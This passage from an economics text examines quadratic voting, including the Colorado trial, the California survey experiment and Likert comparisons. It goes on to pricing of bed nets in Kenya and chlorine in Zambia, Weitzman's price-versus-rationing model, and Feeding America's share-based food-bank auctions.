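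The objection about wealth that applied to the tin market also applies here, because efficiency is measured in dollars. If two voters stand to gain equally but a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the richer one, he buys four times as many votes, although they cost him sixteen times as much. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) explains that organisers can return the money spent on votes to residents or use it to pay for the project. A refund partly compensates poorer voters on the losing side, but it doesn't change the decision.

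The usual reply to this objection is to give every voter equal credits, which stops wealth from affecting the vote but also removes the only basis for comparing strength of preference between people. Someone who spends $100 on votes gives up whatever else the money could have bought, and we can compare that sacrifice with another person's if we know what a dollar is worth to each of them. Credits have no use outside the election, so they don't allow this comparison. Casella and Sanchez write that comparing intensities across individuals is a problem with "no fully satisfactory answer", and switching from dollars to credits only changes which part of it remains unsolved.

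### Forty-one lawmakers and 107 bills

Colorado's budget writers set aside a small sum each year for new spending bills. In 2019 it was about $40 million, and by early April more than 100 bills, costing more than $120 million in total, were competing for it (The Colorado Sun, 2019). Every lawmaker had a reason to call their own bill the most important. The year before, Chris Hansen, a Democratic member of the House Appropriations Committee, had tried giving each House Democrat 15 votes for 15 bills. He ended up with a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support.

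Hansen, by then the committee's chair, turned to quadratic voting after a friend introduced him to Weyl. According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 House Democrats each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) calculated that a member could buy 10 votes for a single bill or 5 votes for each of four. Spreading the tokens over four bills therefore produced 20 votes in all rather than 10, and no member spent all 100 on one bill.

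A bill on the pay gap between men and women ranked first, and five of the top ten bills were on health care. Hansen said the method gave "a better signal with less noise". The trial's results can't be used to check this, because nobody separately measured what the lawmakers cared about. Senate Democrats simply ranked their favourite bills that year, and Rachel Zenzinger, who ran that process, thought it produced a similar outcome with less trouble. The two lists are hard to compare because House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber.

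Two of the session's most significant proposals received few votes. One would ask voters to legalise sports betting and the other to end taxpayer refunds permanently. Hansen said members knew these bills would get their money anyway and did not waste tokens on them. If so, they behaved as the derivation predicts, since votes follow a person's values only when an extra vote is equally likely to matter on every proposal. A low score could then reflect either indifference to a bill or confidence that it would be funded. Party leaders still had a large say and funded some low-ranking bills they considered too important to drop, including one to overhaul sales tax collection.

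Collusion is a more serious worry under quadratic voting than under an ordinary vote, because the first few votes on any issue take so few credits. Suppose two lawmakers each care about only one bill, and each would spend 100 credits to give it 10 votes. If they agree to cast 7 votes for each of the two bills, both bills get 14 votes and each lawmaker spends only 98 credits. When voters pay in money, ten friends can buy one vote each for a total of $10, while one person would pay $100 for ten votes.

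The standard defence against such deals is a secret ballot. Either lawmaker could secretly break the deal by casting 10 votes for his own bill while the other still gave that bill 7, so neither has much reason to trust the other. The defence is weaker among close allies, who would keep their word anyway. The House Democrats voted anonymously on a computer, and Hansen hoped this would make the lobbying somewhat less intense, though he said it did not end it.

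But secrecy also led to the end of the Colorado scheme. By 2021 every Democrat in the legislature was receiving 100 credits, according to Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting, or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021). In January 2024 a Denver judge, David Goldberg, ruled that the anonymous poll broke the state's open meetings law, as KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reported. He did not object to the squared price. Roberts, in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*, quotes him calling the process "a useful tool" and forbidding it only "without full transparency". The Democrats nevertheless adopted a different process that April, as Goodland describes in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. A referendum would not raise the legal problem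 in the same form, because citizens could keep their ballots secret. But legislators answer to the public for their votes, so secrecy, their best protection against vote trading, conflicts with the public's claim to know how they voted.

### Four propositions in California

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting alongside a simpler scheme, storable votes. Each voter casts one ordinary vote on every issue and can add bonus votes to any issue. Unlike quadratic voting, the scheme has no increasing penalty for putting more votes on the same issue. In a large electorate, a voter with several bonus votes does best by putting them all on one issue, so a single bonus vote per person is enough.

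The theory behind the bonus vote gives a rough estimate of its benefit. Suppose there are four issues and voters' intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average intensity is then 0.5, and a voter's strongest of the four averages 0.8. If the bonus vote counts as much as an ordinary one, the expected gain over deciding by coin toss is (4 × 0.5 + 0.8) / (5 × 0.5) = 1.12 times the gain from majority voting, or 12 per cent more.

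In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants voted for or against each of four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot, then divided 100 points among the four according to importance. The propositions concerned bilingual teaching, immigration checks by state police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds.

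About half of them then placed one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. These weights are close to those under the standard rule, where the price in credits is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so 4 credits buy one vote on each of four issues, 1.41 votes on each of two, or 2 votes on one. To give the choices consequences, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

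Neither scheme changed any result. The closest contest was over immigration checks, which lost by 136 to 130 in the plain vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Because one electorate is weak evidence of how a voting rule performs in general, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of respondents. They scored each rule on a scale where 0 per cent meant results no better than coin tosses and 100 per cent meant that the side with more importance points won every proposition.

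| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of plain majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Score of the new scheme | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Share of those electorates left worse off, using respondents' actual choices | 28% | 36% |

The first three rows average over several assumptions about how people vote. The groups differ mainly because majority voting happened to do so well in the quadratic voting group that it left little room for improvement. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the groups and simulated the voting, quadratic voting scored 97 per cent, storable votes 94 and majority voting 89. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the evidence for a gain is suggestive at best.

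The last row of the table reflects voter error. Given the importance points they had assigned, 24 per cent of people in the quadratic group should have chosen the single red vote, but 40 per cent did. By putting all their weight on one issue, these voters sometimes won it for a minority that cared less in total than the majority. The gains still outweighed the losses on average. With people's actual choices, quadratic voting captured about two-thirds of the possible gains that majority voting had missed, and storable votes captured just under a third. In an earlier laboratory study, *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that groups did nearly as well as theory predicts, although their members did not follow the ideal strategy. The members cast more votes on issues that mattered more to them, and getting the exact number right made little difference.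 In the California data, quadratic voting did better when Casella and Sanchez added an ordinary vote on every issue, which reduced the effect of so many red votes.

The benchmark in this study has the same limitation as the credits. Every participant had exactly 100 importance points, so someone passionate about all four propositions counted the same as someone who barely cared about any. The scores can measure whether a scheme reflects people's priorities among the four, but not whether it favours those with the most at stake.

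### Surveys with a budget

Researchers have also used quadratic voting to survey opinion when no decision depends on the result. Surveys usually use a Likert scale, with options ranging, for example, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Respondents can give every issue the top rating, because a rating on one issue doesn't limit their ratings on others.

Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,200 American voters to answer a seven-point scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both in turn. Every version covered the same ten policies, from gun background checks to a higher minimum wage. Among those who answered both ways, 13.1 per cent expressed strong opinions on at least eight policies on the scale, but only 7.2 per cent did so with credits. People using only credits took about 30 seconds longer than people using only the scale and revised their answers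 five times on average rather than once.

Afterwards, the researchers asked which issues people wanted more information about to take action. Among people who used the scale, 42 per cent of the strongest favourable answers came with such a request. Among quadratic respondents, those who had cast four or more votes for a policy were more likely to ask than those who had cast three, a difference that the scale's top answer could not show. But ticking a box for more information is weak evidence that someone cares about an issue. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some used leftover credits to vote on policies they had no view about.

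*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, with money at stake, in two randomised experiments, one about social causes and one about the quality of online video. According to the research group's own summary, Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), each participant had a chance of winning $35 and had to say how much of it they would give to each option. Answers from the quadratic survey matched these donations better than Likert-scale answers did, provided that people had a medium or large number of credits. The lab then tried a fixed budget with a constant price per vote, and a squared price with no budget. In preliminary results, neither differed significantly from the Likert scale. The lab concludes that the fixed budget and the squared price are both necessary, which is plausible, but the lack of a significant difference is not enough to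 show it.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested whether a simple follow-up question could measure strength of preference as well as quadratic voting. Each of 3,551 Americans answered a Likert scale, a Likert scale plus a question about how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic survey. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to donate to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage. Quadratic votes separated large donors from small ones significantly better than the plain Likert scale did. Adding the importance question also seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant on any of the six measures of behaviour.

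Wealth affects donations too, since giving away $50 is a larger sacrifice for a poor respondent than for a rich one. Respondents were randomly assigned to the surveys, so this should affect all three groups alike and leave the comparison between the surveys fair. But a large donation does not prove that a respondent feels strongly. Cavaillé and colleagues also leave open whether two people who both spend 9 credits on a policy care about it equally. They point out that ordinary scales face the same doubt, because people mean different things by "extremely important".

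The extra effort led more people to drop out of the quadratic survey in that study, 6 per cent compared with 1 per cent for the other surveys. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mental effort has held back the use of such surveys, and proposes a screen on which people sort the issues before they vote.

Better information about how strongly people feel is useful to a government only if it changes what officials do. Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* reports a pilot in Brisbane in which city councillors received summaries of residents' opinions from either a quadratic survey or a Likert scale. For each one-point rise in residents' support, measured from 0 to 1, councillors' support rose by 0.74 with the quadratic results and by 0.71 with the Likert results. The pilot found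 no detectable difference, but with fewer than thirty councillors, it could have missed a modest effect.

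## Charging for bed nets and clean water in Kenya and Zambia

Voting credits cannot show which of two people cares more. For some health products, a blood test or a home visit gives evidence of need that does not depend on what the person spent. Researchers can then check whether people who pay more also need the product more.

Aid organisations have argued for years about whether to charge for products like bed nets and clean water. Critics say fees shut out the poor, while supporters say a small charge keeps products from going to people who would never use them. The economist William Easterly wrote in 2006 that selling bed nets to mothers for 50 cents "gets the nets to those who both value them and need them".

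### Four prices for a bed net

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this claim in western Kenya, where malaria spreads year-round. They worked with 20 public prenatal clinics and chose at random what each would charge for a long-lasting insecticide-treated net. Five clinics gave the nets away, five charged 10 Kenyan shillings, three charged 20, and three charged 40 (about 60 US cents). The other four offered no nets and served as a comparison. Even the highest price covered only a tenth of a net's cost and was 10 shillings less than pregnant women in the region normally paid.

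On randomly chosen days, surveyors measured the haemoglobin of every pregnant woman who came. Low haemoglobin, or anaemia, is a common result of repeated malaria. Some weeks later, the surveyors made unannounced visits to 226 women who had taken a net and checked whether it was hanging up.

| | Free | 10 shillings | 20 shillings | 40 shillings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who took a net | 99% | 92% | 82% | 41% |
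| Owners who said they were using it, compared with the free group | – | 13 points lower | 2 points lower | 10 points higher |
| Owners with anaemia | 51% | 60% | 61% | 64% |

Most of the fall in demand came between 20 and 40 shillings. Cohen and Dupas estimate that only a quarter of the women would have bought a net at the usual 50 shillings, though they did not test that price.

The second row shows no steady pattern, and none of its differences is statistically significant. Across all prices, 62 per cent of owners said they were using the net. Many of the rest were waiting for the baby to be born or for an older net to wear out, so an unused net was not necessarily wasted. In a separate study of the general population, Dupas found that about 90 per cent of owners were using their nets a year later, whether or not they had paid for them.

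The buyers at 10, 20 and 40 shillings were no sicker than the area's ordinary patients, although the last row might suggest that higher prices selected sicker women. At the four clinics without nets, 69 per cent of women were anaemic, more than in any group of buyers. The women who got free nets were healthier than average, and Cohen and Dupas suspect that the offer itself explains this. Many had already been to the clinic during the pregnancy and came back early for a net, while the iron tablets from their last visit were still working. However, only 28 women in the haemoglobin sample had paid 40 shillings, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

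Those 28 women did differ from ordinary patients in other ways. They were more likely to be able to read Swahili and had spent more on transport to the clinic. They were also more likely to own animals and to be wearing shoes, though these two differences could be due to chance. The price seems to have selected partly by wealth. About 70 of every 100 patients were anaemic. Free distribution reached nearly all of those 70, while a price of 40 shillings reached about 28 of them.

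### Nets that nobody hung

Charging for a product can raise the share of owners who use it, either by putting off people who would not have used it or by making buyers feel that they should get something for their money, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. To separate the two, Cohen and Dupas surprised some women who had already put their money on the counter. Each drew an envelope that might contain a discount, and some paid nothing. All of them had been willing to pay the posted price, so any difference in use had to come from the payment itself. The 132 women in this comparison used their nets about equally often whatever they paid, but the sample was too small to rule out that a rise of 10 shillings lowered use by as much as 16 percentage points or raised it by as much as 10.

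For a government, the question is how many of the nets lost to a higher price would have protected somebody. Suppose every net in use is worth k to people other than its owner, for instance because it kills mosquitoes that would have bitten the neighbours. Let H be the number of nets in use and N the number lying idle. Cohen and Dupas show that the best subsidy per net is then

k × (change in H) / (change in H + N),

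where both changes are those that a slightly larger subsidy would bring about. If cheaper nets all went into cupboards, the fraction would be 0 and there would be no case for the subsidy. If all of them went into use, it would be 1, and the subsidy should equal the whole benefit to others.

Between 40 shillings and zero, they estimate the fraction at 0.95, with a margin of error from 0.58 to 1.31. The estimate is probably somewhat high. It relies on a finding that 15 per cent of patients at clinics charging 40 shillings were using a net, and the sample for that figure seems to include all the women who didn't buy a net but only some of those who did. Multiplying the 41 per cent who bought a net by the 62 per cent of owners who used theirs gives about 25 per cent instead, which puts the fraction between 0.7 and 0.8. On either estimate, most of the nets that women went without because of the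 charge would have been used.

A buyer's offer also leaves out the benefit to neighbours. In an earlier trial in western Kenya, households without nets gained as much as households with them if they lived within 300 metres of a village that had received nets. Cohen and Dupas combined such evidence with their own in nine scenarios, which differ in how well a net protects its owner and how many people must use nets before others benefit. In the middle scenario, free nets save 27 children's lives per 1,000 patients at $284 per life, and nets sold for 40 shillings save 8 at $339 per life. Free distribution saves more lives in all nine scenarios. Charging costs less per life saved in four of them, but the cost differences are too uncertain to show which policy is cheaper per life saved.

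### A bottle of chlorine in Lusaka

In Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, found more support for charging. They studied Clorin, a bleach solution that kills germs in drinking water. One bottle lasted a family of six about a month and cost around 800 kwacha (25 US cents) in shops.

An earlier draft, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), describes the experiment. Sellers went door to door in five poor districts of Lusaka and reached about 1,000 households. They made each household a single offer of one bottle of Clorin at a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha. A woman who agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a discount of at least 100 kwacha, which made the bottle free in 40 per cent of cases. About two weeks later, surveyors asked whether the household's drinking water contained Clorin and used a test strip to check it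 for chlorine.

The draft sets out the reasoning in a short model. Let W be the most a household would pay and p the price it actually pays. The household uses the Clorin if α + βW + h(p) ≥ ε, where α sets the general level of use, h(p) is the psychological effect of having paid, and ε is a chance element such as a busy week. If β is positive, people who would pay more are also more likely to use the product, so a higher price leaves a larger share of users among the buyers.

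In an ordinary shop, a higher price changes both terms at once. Here the offer price and the price paid vary separately. Suppose two women both pay 200 kwacha, but one had agreed to pay 300 and the other 700. They differ only in what they had been willing to pay, so if women like the second treat their water more often, β must be positive. Comparing women who agreed to the same offer but drew different discounts isolates h(p).

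Households that had agreed to higher prices used Clorin more. Among buyers, use rose 4 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in the offer price, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials. Total use still fell as the price rose, because fewer people bought Clorin, but it fell less than sales did. J-PAL also reports no evidence that higher prices excluded poorer or less educated households. The 2007 draft reported some signs of the psychological effect, with paying anything at all encouraging use, but the published version reports no consistent evidence of it.

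According to the draft, the amount a woman agreed to pay for Clorin predicted her later use of it better than the best combination of household characteristics from an earlier survey. This supports Hayek's claim that an offer can carry knowledge that an official with a questionnaire would miss. But that knowledge concerns intended use, and the experiment did not measure health. A careful household with fairly clean water may treat it every day, while a household that draws from a polluted well doesn't treat its water at all. The price selected people who would use the product, which is only part of what Easterly claimed for bed nets.

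### Why the two results differ

Cohen and Dupas suggest several reasons for the difference. The Zambian sellers never offered Clorin free at the outset, so the experiment does not show how people who would accept only a free bottle would have used it. A net also lasts three years or more, while a bottle lasts a month. Some buyers who had no chlorine in their water after two weeks may have been saving the bottle for the next cholera outbreak, and the survey would have counted them as non-users. Finally, buyers in the two places may have known different amounts about the product.

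In Kenya, a price rise of 10 shillings increased use among owners by an estimated 4 percentage points, but the sample was small enough that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 12. The result is therefore compatible with some selection of users in Kenya as well.

Affordability may be the most important difference. The Zambian team chose Clorin partly because it was cheap. A bottle cost a sixth of what a family of six spent on cooking oil in a week, so most households could afford it. In Kenya, Cohen and Dupas think many women valued a net but could not borrow or save the 40 shillings to buy one. They cite another experiment by Dupas, with prices from zero to $4, in which changing the marketing did not affect demand and higher prices again did not lead to more use. An offer reflects both benefit and wealth (v/λ), so who buys can depend on differences in benefit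 if everyone can easily afford the price, but on poverty if some people cannot.

People decide what to pay based on the benefit they expect, so what they know about a product matters. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effect of Information and Subsidies on Chlorine Usage in Zambia* reports a later experiment with 487 households, in which telling people more about an unfamiliar chlorine product made them respond more strongly to a lower price. A household that turns down such a product at full price may need it badly but not know what it does. Kenyan mothers had heard years of advertising for nets, so ignorance is a less likely reason for them to turn nets down.

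J-PAL's summary of the Kenyan study, *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, says that the study and similar findings for other preventive products helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees. The Zambian result is compatible with that policy, because a higher price there also meant that fewer families drank treated water.

### When a price finds the neediest

More than thirty years before these experiments appeared in print, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price should succeed at this task. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity …?* (Weitzman, 1977) compares a market with the crudest alternative, giving everyone the same amount. He has in mind goods such as medical care, basic food and legal aid, which many societies want to distribute by need whatever they think about incomes in general.

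In his model, a person facing the price p buys

x = A − Bλp + ε.

A and B are the same for everyone. ε measures need, and is positive for people who need more than average and negative for people who need less. λ is the value of a dollar to each person, so a high price puts off a poor person more than a rich one with the same need. Weitzman sets the average of ε at 0 and the average of λ at 1, and assumes the two are unrelated.

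If there are x̄ units per person, the ideal is to give each person x̄ + ε, which is what they would buy if incomes were equal. Equal rationing gives each person x̄, so it misses the ideal by ε. The market price settles where average demand equals x̄, so A − Bp = x̄. Substituting this into the demand equation shows that each person buys x̄ + ε − Bp(λ − 1). Purchases therefore respond fully to need, but they miss the ideal by Bp(λ − 1), so the poor get too little and the rich get too much.

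Weitzman squares these errors and averages them over the population. The result is V(ε) for rationing, the variance of needs, and B²p²V(λ) for the market. The price does better if

V(ε) > B²p²V(λ).

Prices therefore work better than rationing when needs differ a lot and incomes differ little, and rationing works better in the opposite case. The comparison also depends on the price itself. Suppose A is 20, B is 1, V(ε) is 9 and V(λ) is 0.25. With 16 units per person, the price is $4 and the market's error is 4² × 0.25 = 4, which is less than rationing's error of 9. If a bad harvest leaves only 12 units per person, the price rises to $8 and the market's error to 16, so rationing becomes better even though nobody's needs or income have changed.

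Nobody can observe λ directly, but Weitzman shows that purchases are enough to apply the test. The price does better than rationing if more than half of the variance in what people buy remains when we compare only people with the same income. Neither field experiment reports this calculation. In Zambia, household characteristics did little to predict who would use Clorin, which suggests that the price does better there. The Kenyan evidence points towards rationing because the buyers were wealthier.

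The test depends on Weitzman's definition of need, which is how much people buy compared with others on the same income. A sick woman who has never heard that mosquitoes carry malaria would count as having little need for a net. His measure also leaves out benefits to neighbours, and he warns that it ignores where the buyers' money goes, which "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

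### Two doses for four households

A dose of medicine cannot be split into equal shares, so the crude alternative to a price is a lottery. Suppose there are two doses for four households. The figures are invented, and the gains are in units of wellbeing comparable between households.

| Household | Gain from a dose (v) | Value of a dollar (λ) | Highest offer (v/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama | 10 | 4 | $2.50 |
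| Ben | 8 | 1 | $8 |
| Cora | 3 | 1 | $3 |
| Dov | 2 | 0.25 | $8 |

At a price of $5, Ben and Dov buy the doses, and the total gain is 8 + 2 = 10. In a lottery, each household has an even chance of a dose, so the average total is half of the four households' combined gain of 23, or 11.5. The best allocation gives the doses to Ama and Ben, for a total of 18. The price does worse than the lottery because Dov, who is rich and gains least, gets a dose, while Ama, who is poor and gains most, does not. If a dollar were worth 1 to all four, their offers would equal their gains, and Ama and Ben would buy the doses at $5.

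This comparison counts only the medicine. At $5 a dose, the seller also takes in $10. If the seller shares it equally, each household gets $2.50, which raises wellbeing by 10 for Ama, 2.5 each for Ben and Cora, and about 0.6 for Dov. The payments lower Ben's wellbeing by 5 and Dov's by 1.25. In total, the sale and the shared proceeds produce about 19.4, more than giving the doses free to the two households that need them most. But Ama still has no medicine. Whether $2.50 makes up for that depends on whether society cares about her wellbeing as a whole or about her health in particular, which is the case Weitzman's model is meant for.

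In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) take the second view and ask how a planner should design a market when buyers and sellers differ in both v and λ. The planner sees only how people trade, which depends on the ratio of the two, but a low offer may still suggest that the person making it is poor. In the example, a dollar is worth 2.5 on average to the two lowest bidders and about 0.6 to the two highest.

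Their rule depends on where the inequality lies. If sellers are poorer than buyers on the whole, or the reverse, the planner should tax each sale and divide the proceeds equally among everyone on the poorer side. If there are large differences within one side, and people's offers reveal them, it can be better to control the price and ration the good, even though some of it then goes to people who value it less. For buyers, this can mean a high price that guarantees the good and a low price that buys only a chance of it. A cash payment to every buyer would go to Dov as well as Ama, whereas the cheaper, uncertain option mainly attracts people who make low offers.

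The rule therefore works only to the extent that a low offer is a sign of poverty. A planner who could equalise what people have to spend would not need this sign. It might be useful for nets in western Kenya, where the buyers at 40 shillings seem to have been better off than other patients. It would be of little use for Clorin in Lusaka, where households that refused to pay 700 kwacha were, as far as J-PAL's evidence shows, no more likely to be poor than those that agreed.

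## Food bank bidding at Feeding America

Feeding America, the largest hunger-relief organisation in the United States, collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and passes it to more than 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Since 2005, these food banks have bid against one another for truckloads of food. They pay in "shares", an artificial currency that Feeding America hands out according to local poverty. Because Feeding America decides how much each food bank has to spend, the auctions keep prices but remove most of the influence of the food banks' own wealth.

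### Potatoes for Idaho

Until 2005, Feeding America offered donated food to food banks through a queue. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the auctions that replaced it, describes the queue in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). It ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to their "Goal Factor", a measure of need based on the number of poor people in each area. When a donor offered a truckload, Feeding America called the food bank at the top, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse and had to collect the food at its own expense. Feeding America counted the load against the food bank even if it refused, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly.

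The queue worked well by its own standard, since a food bank with a 10 per cent higher Goal Factor received about 10 per cent more food. But it counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter. Food banks also got about three-quarters of their supplies from other donors, and Feeding America knew little about those supplies, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. According to Altmann in *Choice by Design*, the calls also took so long that only about ten food banks could consider a load before it went back to the donor.

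Headquarters lacked the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek described, such as how much room a food bank had in its fridges that day. Selling the food for dollars would have revealed some of this knowledge. But Feeding America feared that food banks in the poorest areas would also be the worst at raising money, so the food would go to the wrong places. Many directors disliked markets altogether. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan and sat on the design committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

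### How shares work

Each food bank starts with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. Feeding America posts the available loads online, about 30 to 40 a day when the system began, and holds auctions at noon and 4 p.m. on weekdays. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America divides all the shares spent that day among the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 100, whether or not it bought anything. When the yearly supply of food grows, Feeding America issues more shares in proportion, so that past prices remain a useful guide to what a load will cost.

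A food bank that sees nothing it wants can save its shares, up to a balance of 200,000. Food banks can also bid below zero, so an unpopular load, such as fizzy drinks, may go to the one that asks for the fewest shares to take it, up to a limit of 2,000. A food bank with too much of something can auction it to the others and keep the shares it earns, less a 10 per cent tax. Prendergast's working paper *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016) explains the tax as a rough way to charge food banks that have plenty of other donors. The committee could not agree on a statistical measure of this outside support, because directors kept pointing out exceptions.

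### One auction with two food banks

Suppose two food banks, Valley and Harbour, serve the same number of poor people and have 8,000 shares each. Valley is in farm country, and its warehouse is full of carrots. Harbour has few local donors, although one sent it some cereal last week. Today's auction offers a truckload of carrots and a truckload of cereal. Either food bank could save its shares for another day and get 4 meals per share, so it should bid at most the number of meals a load would provide, divided by 4. These figures are invented.

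| | Meals eaten if Valley gets it | Valley's highest bid | Meals eaten if Harbour gets it | Harbour's highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 2,000 | 500 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Cereal | 24,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Because winners pay what they bid, both bid somewhat less than their maximum. Valley bids 300 for the carrots and 5,200 for the cereal, and Harbour bids 900 and 4,600. Valley gets the cereal, Harbour gets the carrots, and people eat 40,000 meals. Under the queue, the two had equal claims. If the carrots had arrived when Valley was at the top and Valley had accepted them, Harbour would have received the cereal and people would have eaten only 22,000 meals.

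If these were the only two food banks, each would get back half of the 6,100 spent shares at midnight. Valley would then have 5,850 shares and Harbour 10,150, so Harbour could spend some of what Valley paid for cereal the next day. If a frost then destroyed the crop around Valley, and another load of carrots would provide 18,000 meals there, Valley would bid up to 4,500 shares for it without headquarters having to know about the frost. Harbour could no longer count on winning with a bid of 900.

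The result would be different if the food banks paid in dollars. Suppose Valley has generous local backers and could get only 4 more meals from another dollar, while Harbour could get 40. Valley would pay up to $500 for the carrots (2,000 ÷ 4) and Harbour only $400 (16,000 ÷ 40), so Valley would buy them, even though most would rot there.

### What makes a share worth the same to everyone

The example assumes that a share is worth 4 meals to both food banks. Equal budgets alone do not guarantee this, just as equal voting credits do not show which of two voters cares more. The model in Prendergast's working paper adds a condition that does. Some foods, such as cereal, are so scarce that no food bank ever has enough for all its clients, so one more pound always does the same amount of good, k. If cereal costs p shares a pound and every food bank buys some, a share is worth k/p to all of them,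 and a higher bid for carrots indicates a greater benefit.

Under this condition, and if no single bidder can influence prices, an equal number of shares per client leads to the best possible allocation. Let D be the average amount of carrots per client that food banks get from other donors, μ one food bank's supply as a multiple of that average, and S the amount per client that Feeding America distributes. The food bank should then win

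(1 − μ)D + S

pounds per client. If D is 10 and S is 4, Valley, with a μ of 1.3, wins 1 pound per client, and Harbour, with a μ of 0.7, wins 7. Both end up with 14 pounds in total. Feeding America distributes less than a third of the carrots, yet the auctions even out the whole supply. If μ were 1.5, the formula would give minus 1 pound, which means that Valley should put some of its own carrots up for auction.

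The model uses k to compare benefits between people, on the assumption that a pound of cereal does as much good for a client in Idaho as for one in Mississippi. That is easy to accept for staple food and hungry people, but a vote on ten policies includes nothing that can be assumed to benefit every voter equally.

The condition holds only roughly, because some food banks leave many of their shares unspent. A food bank with many unspent shares could outbid a needier one for cereal because it has little other use for them. The cap of 200,000 limits this, and the purchases Prendergast reports suggest it has not been a serious problem on average.

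### What the bids revealed

Staff at headquarters knew that food banks preferred cereal to fresh produce, but not how strongly. Between 2005 and 2011, a food bank could buy 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. The ratio depends on the data and the method. Prendergast's Chicago Booth essay *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks* gives 35, and a regression in the working paper gives 143. Cereal, nappies and pasta each sold for more than three times the price of the median good.

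These prices reflect how much food banks want more of a food, given what they already have. Produce sells for almost nothing because so many other donors supply it. A low price can also understate how much food banks want something. If a food bank in Tennessee badly needs vegetables and sees a load nearby, it can bid very little, because food banks further away expect to find produce closer to home tomorrow.

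The food banks' purchases differed enormously, though the old system had distinguished them only by size. About a quarter of them now received less than half as much food by weight as before, and another quarter received at least twice as much. Prendergast calls those that bought more of the expensive foods than average "food rich" and the rest "food poor". If both groups had spent the same proportion of their shares, a typical food-rich food bank would have given up about 760,000 pounds a year of cheaper food for about 110,000 pounds of the more expensive kinds. A typical food-poor one would have gained 390,000 pounds of cheaper food and given up 60,000 pounds of the more expensive kinds. In fact, the food rich also left more shares unspent, which lowered prices, so the food poor received 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones than under the queue.

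Altmann looked for evidence that individual bids reflect local stocks, using 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017. In the days after a food bank won a load of some type, such as refrigerated food, it was 35 per cent less likely than usual to bid on that type again. Its bidding on other types fell by only about 3 per cent, so a shortage of shares cannot be the main reason. Altmann had no data on the food banks' inventories and inferred them from bidding patterns like this one. In his model, changes in stocks account for 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding.

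### More food, shorter drives and a disputed total

Donations rose sharply when the auctions began. In the first seven months, Feeding America allocated 192 million pounds of food, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022), the published version of the working paper, puts the eventual rise at over 100 million pounds a year. Some increase was to be expected, because headquarters could accept loads it would once have turned down for fear of not placing them in time, and food banks themselves put about 12 million pounds a year up for auction. But all food banks switched on the same day, so they can't be compared with one another the way phone zones in Kerala can. Hurricane Katrina also struck within two months of the switch and may have prompted donations, though supply stayed high for years afterwards. Prendergast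 adds that some of the extra food would have reached charities by another route.

The effect on waste is less certain, because Prendergast's 2016 and 2017 papers give no count of spoiled food before and after bidding began. Food banks now seldom have to take yogurt they have no room for. Truckers usually collect a load within 12 hours, whereas some loads used to sit for three days, according to the Chicago Booth essay. Both changes should reduce spoilage. Food banks also choose loads closer to home, and the average trip fell from about 1,000 miles to 650, according to the essay. Prendergast estimates this saves $16 million a year.

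To value the better match between food and food banks, the working paper starts from how far food banks moved away from the equal portions they got under the queue. Suppose the value of one more pound falls by b for each pound per client a food bank already has. The average gain is then ½bV, where V is the variance in the pounds per client that food banks chose. Valley and Harbour each moved 3 pounds from the average of 4, so V is 9. If b is 2 shares, the gain is 9 shares per client.

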